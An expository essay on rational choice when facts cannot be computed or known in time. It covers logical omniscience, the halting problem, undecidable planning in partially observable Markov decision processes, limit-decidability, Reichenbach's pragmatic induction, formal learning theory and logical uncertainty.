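# Acting rationally on facts that cannot be derived or known in time

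## Kinds of fact an agent cannot work out before it must act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know which option is best. Usually the missing fact concerns the world, such as tomorrow's weather, and more evidence would supply it. Sometimes the agent has all the evidence and still cannot work out the fact, because the calculation takes too long or because no calculation leads there. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The digit has a definite value, but nobody has computed it and probably nobody can. Most people would take the 0.6, reasoning that a digit no one can predict is worth about 0.5. The standard theory of rational choice does not support that reasoning.

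### Expected utility and logical omniscience

In the standard theory, an agent chooses an *act*, and the outcome depends on both the act and the *state* of the world, meaning everything relevant that the agent does not control. The agent has a *credence* in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and these credences add up to 1. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will occur. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. A ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent should prefer a sure payoff of 0.6. If the ticket instead pays 1 if the digit of π is 1, and the agent's credence in that is p, its expected utility is p, and the agent should prefer it to the sure 0.6 only if p is above 0.6.

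The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the argument for the rule in the form that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it in 1944. A prospect is a list of consequences with their probabilities. The argument assumes that an agent can rank any two prospects and that its rankings are never circular. It also assumes that whenever the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to it as Q, and that mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison never reverses the comparison. If all this holds, there are numbers u(x), one for each consequence x, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the larger sum p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences, so the theory also covers agents who are not given probabilities.

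The laws of probability give credence 1 to whatever holds in every possible state, and a digit of π, unlike the weather, is the same in every possible state. So p, the agent's credence that the digit is 1, must be exactly 1 if the digit is 1 and exactly 0 if it is 0. A credence of one half breaks the laws either way. This is the assumption of *logical omniscience*, that the agent is certain of every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. An agent that obeys the theory takes the digit if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0, and the only instruction that follows from this is to compute the digit.

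Savage himself raised the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Under the theory, anyone who bets on a remote digit of π must first work out the digit, even when doing so costs more than the bet could win. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. He suspected paradox but could not prove it. (The journal misprinted the passage; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it from Savage's draft.) Hacking opened *Slightly more realistic personal probability* with the same passage and answered it by making what is possible for a person depend on what that person has worked out.

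Calling omniscience an ideal, like a frictionless plane, defends the theory well enough where an agent can get closer to the ideal by trying harder, but it gives somebody who cannot compute the digit no reason to prefer either option. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have, in the environments where they live. He called the idea *bounded rationality*. Much of the work under that name is psychology, but here too a rule for choosing should be one that the chooser can carry out.

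### Five kinds of underivable fact

"The agent cannot work it out" covers several different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The digit of π is *computable, but not in the time available*. Programs exist that would eventually print it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that many practical problems are like this, including finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, planning in a two-player game, and judging whether a cipher is safe. A faster machine or a longer deadline helps with all of them. The judgement that the digit is worth a half also rests on the well-supported but unproved conjecture that the digits look random to any agent with limited time. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has established whether a program can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

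Other questions are *undecidable*, so a faster machine does not help. The classic example is whether a given computer program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program answers this correctly for every program. Suppose a program H did. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "never halts". H's answer about D would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Ordinary rules of reasoning can have this problem too. Kelly and Schulte (1995), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the rule "disbelieve any claim that the evidence logically contradicts" is unworkable even for agents with unlimited computing resources, unless they are omniscient.

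Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, so this result does not show that the halting question is undecidable for any particular program. Take a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true and halts if the conjecture is false, and mathematicians do not know which. Now take two more programs, one that just prints "yes" and one that just prints "no". One of them prints the correct answer to the question "does the Goldbach program halt?", so an algorithm that settles the question exists, although no one can tell which of the two it is. The same is true of any finite list of n yes-or-no questions, since one of the 2^n possible lists of answers is right.

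An agent learns very little about a question from the fact that it belongs to an undecidable class. The halting problem is undecidable, but it is easy to see that a program that prints 7 and stops will halt. The agent does learn that any method it uses for the whole class will, in some cases, give a wrong answer or no answer.

A sentence is *independent* of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove it nor refute it. The best-known example is the consistency of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if the usual axioms for the whole numbers are consistent, they do not prove the sentence that expresses their own consistency. If they prove nothing false, they do not refute it either. An agent could be offered a bet on this sentence, in the form of a bet that a program will run forever, where the program lists every proof from the axioms and stops if one ends in "0 = 1". Watching the program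 could settle the bet only if it halted. Independence is also relative to the axioms. The usual axioms of set theory do prove that arithmetic is consistent, but an agent that relies on them has to trust stronger assumptions than the ones it was worried about, and those assumptions, if consistent, do not prove their own consistency either.

Independence is connected to undecidability. Suppose a program could print a list of true axioms that proved, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. Then anyone could decide whether a given program halts by running it while searching for such a proof, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Turing proved that no general method can decide this. So for any true axioms an agent adopts, if a program can list them, some programs run forever but the axioms do not prove that they do.

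An agent may also be unable to work out a fact because *no data identify* it. Suppose that in an enormous randomised trial of a drug, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone ill who would otherwise have recovered. Both hypotheses predict the same recovery rates however large the trial becomes, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A regulator who wants to ban any drug that harms more than a tenth of its users needs to know which hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, new data multiply the ratio of the regulator's credences in the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to those data. The second ratio is always 1 here, so the credences never change. Logical omniscience would not help the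 regulator. Expected utility theory still gives a recommendation, because it permits any credence between 0 and 1, but that recommendation rests entirely on the regulator's initial credences.

Lastly, the fact may *depend on the agent's own choice*. In a case from Oesterheld and colleagues, one option is worth 1/2 for certain, and the other is worth 1 if the agent's program takes the first option on this same problem and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knows it will take the first option should switch, because the second is then worth 1. If it knows it will take the second, it should switch back, because the second is then worth 0. A similar problem arises with Turing's program D and can arise in games between players who predict each other.

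### When the best plan is itself undecidable

In the examples so far, somebody had written a bet around a fact the agent could not work out. Planning problems can depend on such facts even when nobody has put them there deliberately. Suppose that a system is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the system moves at random to a new state with probabilities that the agent knows. The agent sees only signals that may carry little information about the state, and there is no fixed last step. Researchers call this an infinite-horizon *partially observable Markov decision process*. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above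 a given threshold. Their longer paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), gives the result for several ways of scoring a plan, including total reward, average reward and the avoidance of bad states.

The proof uses the theorem that the emptiness problem for *probabilistic finite automata* is undecidable. Such an automaton has a fixed, finite memory. It reads a word letter by letter, tossing coins as it goes, and then accepts or rejects the word, so each word has a probability of acceptance. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word's probability exceeds a given threshold.

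This is easily turned into a planning problem. The letters become the agent's actions, the automaton's memory states become the hidden states of the system, and acceptance becomes the goal. The agent receives the same uninformative signal at every step, so a plan is just a list of actions, which corresponds to a word, and it succeeds with the same probability that the automaton accepts that word. Choosing actions at random does not help, because a random plan's success rate is an average over words, and an average cannot be greater than every one of its terms. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) makes this argument for problems with a single possible observation, and covers random strategies too.

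Nasu and Honda first proved the theorem about automata in 1969. Condon and Lipton sketched a proof in 1989 that is easier to follow, and Rote (2024) presents it in full in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. The proof starts from a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer with a finite control and two counters that it can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. Such a machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts. If a machine halts, its run can be recorded as a word, with a block of repeated letters representing each counter's value at each step. The automaton has to check whether a word is a genuine record. It can easily check the format and the order of the control states, but it cannot directly check that the counters change correctly from one step to the next, because the blocks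 may be too long for its finite memory to count.

The automaton can avoid this problem by tossing coins. To compare a block of i letters with a block of j letters, it tosses a red coin twice for each letter of the first block, an orange coin twice for each letter of the second, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter in both blocks. A coin is lucky if all its tosses come up heads. The verdict is "different" if red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, and "same" if blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is. Any other result gives no verdict, which is nearly always what happens.

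When i = j, every coin gets 2i tosses and the two verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin gets 20 tosses and is lucky with probability 1/2^20, while blue and green get 32 tosses each, so the chance that either is lucky is at most 2/2^32. "Different" is then at least 2^11, or 2,048, times as likely as "same". This holds in general only if the block lengths differ by at least 12, so the automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12 and returns "different" outright when the remainder is not zero.

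The input word repeats the record many times. On each copy, the automaton runs one such comparison for each counter at each step. It marks the record correct if every comparison comes out "same" and incorrect if every one comes out "different", and otherwise it moves on to the next copy. It accepts at the first "correct" mark and rejects after ten "incorrect" marks. For a genuine record the two marks are equally likely, so the probability that ten "incorrect" marks come first is 1 in 1,024, and with enough copies the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, no genuine record exists, and the automaton rejects every word with probability at least 0.99.

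Because those two outcomes are so far apart, we can restate the result as the opening choice. The agent can take a sure 0.6, or attempt the planning problem and win 1 if it reaches the goal. If the two-counter machine halts, some plan makes the attempt worth more than 0.99. If it does not halt, no plan makes the attempt worth more than 0.01. A program that picked the better option in every such choice would decide which two-counter machines halt, which no program can do. No program can even estimate the value of the best plan to within 0.3 in every case, since that would also decide halting.

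I think this would be less worrying than it first appears for an agent with actual plans to make, if some of the examples were not so small. One reassurance is that the plans in the proof are extremely long. By Rote's estimate, the word must repeat the record of an m-step run about 5 × 4^(m²) times, which for a run of ten steps is about 8 × 10^60 copies. Another is that if the agent will stop after some fixed number of steps, it has only finitely many plans to compare, so the problem is again computable, but takes too much computation to solve.

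Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose that each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Then everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 in total, so an agent that accepts a plan within 0.01 of the best need only compare plans of 66 steps. With two actions and no useful signals, there are 2^66 such plans, about 7 × 10^19. The exact threshold question is still undecidable with discounting. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, the undecidability result was extended to approximation without qualification, but in 2003 Madani and colleagues claimed it for approximation only when the objective is undiscounted.

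Whether a plan beats a numerical threshold remains undecidable even for controllers with finite memory, as *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs a single automaton with just seven states for which the problem is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. In planning terms, even if an agent knows exactly how this seven-state world works, no algorithm can take its initial credences about the state and always determine whether some list of actions gives it a better than one-in-seven chance of ending at the goal.

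### What a theory can promise

Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory of rational choice for limited agents can specify the best way to spend ten hours of computing for every problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture. The two one-line programs help explain why. The best program for a single yes-or-no question is whichever one immediately prints the right answer, but an agent that doesn't know the answer can't tell which program that is. Similarly, a credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture will turn out better than a credence of 0.5 if the conjecture is true and worse if it is false, and nothing short of the answer makes either credence the right one.

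Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and perhaps that makes 0.9 a more sensible probability for it than 0.1. But this is presumably because conjectures with a record like that have tended to hold up, which is already a judgement about many cases.

An agent can be held to a standard over many choices. Suppose that in round t it can take either a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π or a sure amount x that varies by round. If the digits are as unpredictable as they look, the best it can do on average is to take the digit when x is below one half and the sure amount when x is above it. An agent that keeps taking the digit over a sure 0.6 will average about 0.5 per round, leaving it about 100 units behind after a thousand rounds. It can notice this from its own rewards, without computing any digit in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues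 therefore require that an agent *learn* to value such digits at one half, but they let it start with a different value. By this standard, taking the digit once, as in the opening example, is not irrational, but continuing to do so round after round is. The standard sets no deadline for learning, so an agent can still meet it after any finite run of bad choices.

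## Guessing and revising on an undecidable question

No algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will halt. An agent that has to act anyway can still guess, keep watching the program, and revise its guess. One very simple method eventually settles on the right answer for every program.

### The daily halting bet

Suppose that every morning an agent must bet one unit on whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The program then runs for one more step during the day. The agent bets on "runs forever" until the program stops, and on "stops" from then on.

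If the program never stops, the agent is right from the first morning. If the program stops on day 500, the agent loses 500 bets, switches once, and is right every morning after that. So whatever the program, the agent changes its mind at most once and ends on the right answer. An agent that instead bets on "stops" until it sees proof to the contrary may stay wrong forever, because no amount of running proves that a program will never stop.

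The agent may never find out that it is right. If the program has run for a billion days without halting, the agent has either won every bet so far or lost every one, and everything it has seen is consistent with both possibilities. If the program does run forever, no one can ever pay out the agent's winnings. The halting question is *decidable in the limit*, which means that some procedure changes its answer only finitely many times and ends on the right one, though no signal marks the last change.

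The agent also cannot work out beforehand how many bets it might lose. Turing machines are simple abstract computers, and only finitely many of them have two symbols and a control table of n states. There is therefore a longest run among those that halt when started on a blank tape, and the *busy beaver function* gives its length. For two, three, four and five states it is 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps, though nobody proved the last value until 2024. Nobody knows the value for six states, but it is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

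No program can compute an upper bound on this function for every n. If one could, an agent could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for the computed number of steps and concluding that a machine still running would never stop. Each program has a limit on how many bets an agent can lose on it, which is zero if the program never stops and otherwise the number of the day it stops, but no algorithm can compute such a limit for every program.

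If the agent can choose its own stakes, it can keep its total loss on any program below two units by staking one unit on the first day, half a unit on the second, a quarter on the third and so on. But this also limits its winnings to about two units, however long it goes on being right.

### Which questions a guesser can settle

The general theory comes from two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses about each problem they receive. Such an algorithm solves a class of problems in the limit if, for each problem, it gives the same correct answer at every step after some finite point. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary idea of a decision procedure in two ways. The procedure may change its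 answer any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether its current answer is final.

A yes-or-no question about x is decidable in the limit if some computable function f(x, y) equals 1 for all large enough y when the answer is yes, and 0 for all large enough y when the answer is no. For the halting question, f(x, y) is 1 if program x stops within y steps and 0 otherwise.

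Putnam also worked out exactly which questions have such a function. A claim is *refutable* if a mechanical search will eventually disprove it whenever it is false. "This program never stops" is refutable, because if the program does stop, running it will eventually show that. A question is decidable in the limit exactly when each of its two answers can be written as "at least one claim on this list is true", where every claim on the list is refutable and a program can print the list, which may be infinite.

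If the question has this form, an agent can merge the two lists into one and always guess the answer that goes with the earliest claim not yet refuted. Only the list for the right answer contains a true claim. Every false claim ahead of the first true one is eventually refuted, and after that the guess never changes. This is a slightly simplified version of Putnam's procedure. Conversely, if some guessing procedure works, then the answer "yes" means that the guesses are all yes from step 1 on, or from step 2 on, or from step 3 on, and so forth. Running the procedure will eventually refute any of these claims that is false. The same holds for "no".

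Kelly proved a theorem of the same form for questions about observations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates it with swans. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings can refute either hypothesis, since any black swans seen so far might be the exceptions. Someone who kept the first hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it would keep it forever, even if every later swan were black. But "all but finitely many are white" means "at most one is black, or at most two are black, or …", and each of these can be refuted. One method that works is to switch to the other hypothesis whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

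An agent would prefer to know in advance how many times it might have to switch its answer. Putnam showed that a question has one cap on switches for all inputs exactly when it can be built from finitely many questions like the halting question, using "and", "or" and "not". "Does exactly one of these two programs stop?" needs at most two switches, from no to yes when one program stops and back to no if the other does. "Does an odd number of the programs on this list stop?" may need as many switches as the list has programs, so no single cap covers lists of every length.

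Some questions are only *verifiable in the limit*, meaning that a procedure settles on "yes" whenever the answer is yes but may keep changing its guess forever when the answer is no. One example is whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs. The agent runs the program on all inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and guesses "finitely many" except when the program has just halted on a new input. If the program halts on only finitely many inputs, the guess is eventually right and stays right. If it halts on infinitely many, the agent keeps returning to the wrong guess.

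An argument much like Turing's shows that a better procedure would not fix this. If a procedure G could decide the question in the limit for every program, we could write a program D that, on input n, runs G on D's own code and halts as soon as G outputs "finitely many" as its n-th guess or a later one. If G settles on "finitely many", D halts on every input, so G is wrong. If G settles on "infinitely many" from its m-th guess on, D never halts on any input from m upwards. It therefore halts on only finitely many inputs, and G is wrong again.

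Taking limits of limits does answer questions like this. For each m, one asks whether the program halts on any input beyond m, which is decidable in the limit, and then whether the answers settle as m grows. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) proved in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* that finitely many such repetitions are enough to obtain any function definable in arithmetic. This is not much use to an agent that must bet, because each answer in the outer sequence is the limit of another endless sequence, and the agent never obtains it.

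### Reichenbach's posits

Putnam described a person who uses a trial-and-error procedure as always "positing" that the latest answer is correct. The word comes from his teacher Hans Reichenbach, who used it for a wager, a statement that one treats as true in order to act, without knowing that it is true. Pincock (2021), in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, describes posits as decisions that Reichenbach thought should be the basis of an empiricist theory of knowledge.

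David Hume argued that nobody can show, without circularity, that the future will resemble the past. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepts that argument but denies that acting on induction requires such a proof. He compares us to a patient who is right to have an operation because his doctor, who does not know whether it will save him, knows that nothing else could.

The doctor's knowledge rests on past cases, so Reichenbach needed an argument for induction that does not rest on them. He took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a relative frequency. The frequency of successes in a series has the limit p if, for any margin, however small, it eventually stays within that margin of p. His rule is to posit that the limit equals the frequency observed so far. In an example Briesen gives in *In Defence of Science*, 800 of the first 1,000 people who eat a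 certain mushroom die, so the rule puts the limit at 0.8. If the frequency has a limit, the rule's guesses approach it, because each guess is the frequency observed so far. If there is no limit, no method can find one.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in the halting bet, where the agent ends up right on every program. Reichenbach admits that the world may be too disorderly for frequencies to have limits. He calls the posits at the top of the system "blind" because nobody can say how probable they are. He counts scientific knowledge as a whole as a blind posit.

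Briesen thinks the most serious problem is that a predictor can succeed where no limit exists. For example, a series might run one success, two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of successes swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every outcome. Reichenbach answered a similar objection about soothsayers by pointing out that a reliable soothsayer's success rate has a limit, which his rule would find if applied to the soothsayer's predictions. Briesen notes that this supports using the rule to assess predictors but doesn't explain why anybody should use it on the events themselves.

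Another objection is that, in a world without limits, a person who suspended judgement would at least avoid false beliefs. Briesen replies that people have to make predictions to survive, and grants that this is a practical reason rather than an epistemic one. I think a practical reason is enough for an agent that must act. Declining a bet is also an option, and the agent needs some basis for preferring it.

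### Rival rules and the next bet

Infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One of them adds 4/n to the frequency observed after n trials, with guesses capped at 1. After five successes in ten trials, Reichenbach's rule gives 0.5 and this one gives 0.9, so an agent choosing between a sure 0.6 and a ticket that pays 1 on a success would turn down the ticket under the first rule and take it under the second. After 4,000 trials the two rules differ by only 0.001. Reichenbach knew about such rules and replied that the uncorrected frequency carries the smallest risk. He also said that the choice matters little because all the rules reach the same limit, but it matters a great deal to someone betting on the eleventh trial.

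In *On vindicating induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon tried to rule out the rivals with two further requirements. First, the guesses must obey the basic arithmetic of frequencies. The rule that adds 4/n fails this if the agent also applies it to failures, since in the example it gives 0.9 for both successes and failures, which should sum to 1. Second, a guess should not depend on the words used to describe the outcomes. A rule that starts by dividing its confidence equally among the named outcomes violates this, because it gives "red" one half if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but one third if they are "red", "blue" and "green". Salmon argued that every rival runs into a contradiction. But because of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, he had to restrict which descriptions count to keep Reichenbach's own rule from doing the same.

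An agent that follows Reichenbach's rule still does not know that its next bet is a good one. If a series begins with 1,000 successes and then consists entirely of failures, the rule gives an estimate of 1 after 1,000 trials, although the limit is 0. Briesen accepts this but holds that it is still rational to use a method guaranteed to find the limit eventually. Reichenbach appealed to a "practical limit", a frequency that settles soon enough for people to use, but his argument does not show that frequencies settle that soon.

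The halting bet has the same two weaknesses. An agent that bets on "stops" for the first 10^100 days and then follows the simple rule also ends up right on every program.

### Ranking rules by their reversals

According to Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, Reichenbach's argument has almost no philosophical following today, but it inspired *formal learning theory*, the study of which methods of inquiry are sure to reach the truth and how efficiently. Learning theorists reply to the complaint about the short run by adding a second aim. Besides ending on the right answer, a rule should change its answer as few times as possible.

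In a small example based on Goodman's puzzle, an agent examines one emerald a day. Either all the emeralds are green, or they are green until some day and blue from then on. After two green emeralds, both "all are green" and "they turn blue on day 3" fit everything the agent has seen.

An agent that guesses "all green" until it sees a blue emerald reverses at most once. If it starts instead with "they turn blue on day 3" and the third emerald is green, it has to give up that guess. Suppose it moves to "all green". If the fifth emerald is then blue, it has to change again, which makes two reversals.

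The same thing can happen to any rule that predicts a change of colour while every emerald so far has been green. If the emeralds stay green, the agent must at some point switch to "all green", or it would never be right if they all are. A blue emerald can then force a second reversal. So while the emeralds are green, an agent that wants to be sure of at most one reversal must either guess "all green" or give no opinion. The argument depends only on which observations are possible, not on which colour words the agent uses. If "green" means "still running" and "blue" means "stopped", the argument also supports the simple rule in the halting bet, at least for an agent that only watches the program without reading its code.

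The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a general form of this result that ranks hypotheses by simplicity. Hypotheses that some finite set of observations could establish get rank 0. Once those are removed, the remaining hypotheses that observations could then establish get rank 1, and so on. In the emerald example, each "turns blue on day t" has rank 0 and "all green" has rank 1. If every hypothesis gets a rank this way, the highest rank is the lowest limit on reversals that any reliable rule can guarantee. A rule that achieves this limit adopts a hypothesis only if it outranks every other hypothesis that still fits the evidence.

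The criterion can pick out sensible guesses in real science. The same entry describes a method for inferring conservation laws in particle physics, which always adopts laws that allow every reaction seen so far and forbid as many others as possible. With n known particles, it needs at most n reversals, and it is the only method that minimises them. From the current evidence, it infers laws that make the same predictions as the conservation laws physicists use, including those for electric charge and baryon number.

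This is a good answer to the complaint that convergence puts no limits on the next guess, but only for some questions. When two hypotheses are equally simple, minimising reversals means giving no opinion until the evidence separates them, which doesn't help an agent that has to bet before then. Even in the emerald case, an agent could give no opinion for a thousand days without breaking the rule. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, therefore treats fast convergence as a separate aim.

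Counting reversals cannot rank the reliable rules in the swan case. A run of white swans can push any reliable rule to "white", a longer run of black ones can then push it to "black", and this can happen any number of times, so every reliable rule has the same worst case, an unlimited number of reversals. The same is true of Reichenbach's frequencies, because any finite record is compatible with any limit. So the reply does not meet the original objection, because it does not show that his rule is better than the one that adds 4/n.

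For statistical questions, learning theorists look instead at a method's chance of giving the right answer, assuming that the trials are independent and all have the same probabilities. A reversal in this setting is a drop in that chance as the sample grows, for example from 90% with 1,000 patients to 80% with 1,500. Genin (2018), whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, found that common statistical methods have such reversals, but that in many situations a method can keep them below any chosen size. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independent trials, and Reichenbach had tried to do without any such assumption.

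A rule with fewer reversals in the worst case can also lose more bets. Suppose that 90 of 100 programs stop on day 6 and the other 10 run forever. The simple rule loses six bets on each of the 90, or 540 in all. An agent that bets on "stops" for the first ten days and then follows the simple rule loses ten bets on each of the other 10, or 100 in all. Its worst case is two reversals instead of one, because a program might stop on day 11. To have good reason to choose the second rule, the agent would need some idea, before running the programs, of how likely they are to stop early.

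## Giving probabilities to unproved statements

An agent may want to know how likely a program is to stop early before running it. This is a question about mathematics, since the program's code already settles whether it will stop on day 6. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a statement that logic or mathematics already makes true or false, but that the agent has not worked out. The standard theory allows only credences of 0 and 1 in such statements, and according to the best-known argument for that theory, an agent that uses any number in between will lose money by doing so.

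### Sure losses that the agent can and cannot see

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Dutch book arguments assume that an agent with credence p in a statement will pay any price below p for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true, and will sell such a ticket for any price above p. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.5 to some remote binary digit of π being 1, and 0.4 to its being 0. It will sell a ticket on the first statement for 0.51 and on the second for 0.41, taking in 0.92. Since a binary digit is always 0 or 1, it must pay out 1 and so loses 0.08. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments like this to show that credences should obey the laws of probability.

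The same reasoning seems to show that a rational agent must be logically omniscient. Suppose the digit is 1, and the agent now has a credence of 0.5 in each statement. It will sell a ticket on "the digit is 1" for 0.6 and lose 0.4. The digit is 1 in every possible state of the world, so this loss is also certain, and a single bet makes a Dutch book. The agent is safe only if it has credence 1 in the true statement and 0 in the false one.

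Hacking answered in 1967 that the two losses are different. Anyone who knows what a binary digit is can foresee the first loss, but the agent could foresee the second only by knowing the digit, and a bookmaker would also have to know it to exploit the agent. In Hacking's view, a set of bets counts against an agent only if the agent could tell, from what it has worked out so far, that the bets must lose. An agent that has not computed the digit must allow that it could be 0, in which case selling the ticket for 0.6 makes money. Hacking allowed even for someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, but does not know q because they never put the two together.

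Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, turns this into a general rule. A world is *personally possible* for an agent if the agent has not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or other means. The agent's credence in each statement should be a weighted average of that statement's truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) across the personally possible worlds, with the same world weights used for every statement.

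In his example, an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but the agent hasn't examined C's structure. All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, so any credences are allowed, even a lower credence in C than in A. When the agent notices what C means, only four combinations remain possible. Its credence in C must now be at least as high as its credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two.

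The agent might then have credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", which imply a probability of 1/6 that both are true. If the agent works out that A and B cannot both be true, it rules out that possibility and divides the probabilities of the remaining ones by 5/6. Its credence in A falls to 1/10, in B to 3/5 and in "A or B" to 7/10. So an agent can learn a logical fact much as it learns the result of an experiment.

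Pettigrew does not endorse Dutch book arguments, but he shows that the rule also follows from an argument about accuracy that James Joyce introduced in 1998. One measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth. With credences of 0.5 in "the digit is 1" and 0.4 in "the digit is 0", the total inaccuracy is 0.41 if the digit is 1 and 0.61 if it is 0. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way, and the agent can see this without knowing the digit. Credences of 1 and 0 would be even more accurate if the digit is 1, but an agent that has not ruled out 0 must also consider that case, in which they would be the least accurate credences possible.

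### How much an agent has worked out

All of this depends on which worlds an agent has ruled out, and critics doubt that anyone can say which ones those are. Sinan Dogramaci argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) that the rule is empty, because for any statement there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that there may be no statement that everyone must be certain of, but each person still has some that they must be certain of. A logic teacher who has derived the same formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, so the teacher makes a mistake if their credence in it slips to one half.

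Another objection is that the rule may still be too demanding. A statement might be true in every personally possible world without the agent realising it, and the agent would then have to be certain of something it hadn't noticed. Pettigrew says that this cannot happen, because an agent cannot rule out every world where a statement is false without realising it. A sudoku puzzle makes this hard to accept. If reading the clues and understanding the puzzle's rules excludes every grid that breaks them, only the solution is left, and the person should be certain of it before starting work. If it excludes only the grids that the person has considered, the rule requires very little, which is close to Dogramaci's complaint.

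Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring object that Hacking's approach leaves out what people can infer with the resources they have. Their *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020) makes the constraints on an agent's credences depend on the inferences it can make. This looks like the right sort of answer to the sudoku problem, since an easy puzzle and a hard one differ only in how much inference they take. Pettigrew regards their theory as compatible with his own. He describes what an agent should do with its credences after learning a logical truth, while they describe how it comes to learn one.

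Haim Gaifman set a different limit on the deductions that an agent's credences must respect. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the agent has a limited stock of sentences, and only deductions made entirely from those sentences constrain its credences. Suppose the stock contains "91 is prime" and the statements that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91. No deduction using only these sentences shows that 91 is composite, so the agent may give "91 is prime" a credence of one half. Once it adds "91 = 7 × 13", a one-step deduction brings that credence down to 0. Similarly, a sudoku player has to be certain of the solution only when the stock contains the intermediate steps that lead to it.

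This makes clear what an agent is answerable for, at least once someone has chosen the stock. The check can still take too long. A hundred unrelated sentences can be true or false in 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and an agent that had to go through them all would again face a computation it couldn't finish in time.

In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), the statistician I. J. Good called a probability *dynamic* if it can change through thinking or calculation, without new evidence about the world. For example, a chess player may revise the probability of winning from a position after ten minutes of analysis, though no piece has moved. The ordinary theory requires equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but Good required this only once the agent has seen that they are equivalent.

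### Is this number prime?

An agent might know only that a particular whole number is near 10^100. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers near a large N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(10^100) is about 230, the agent can start with a credence of about 1/230, or 0.0043, that the number is prime.

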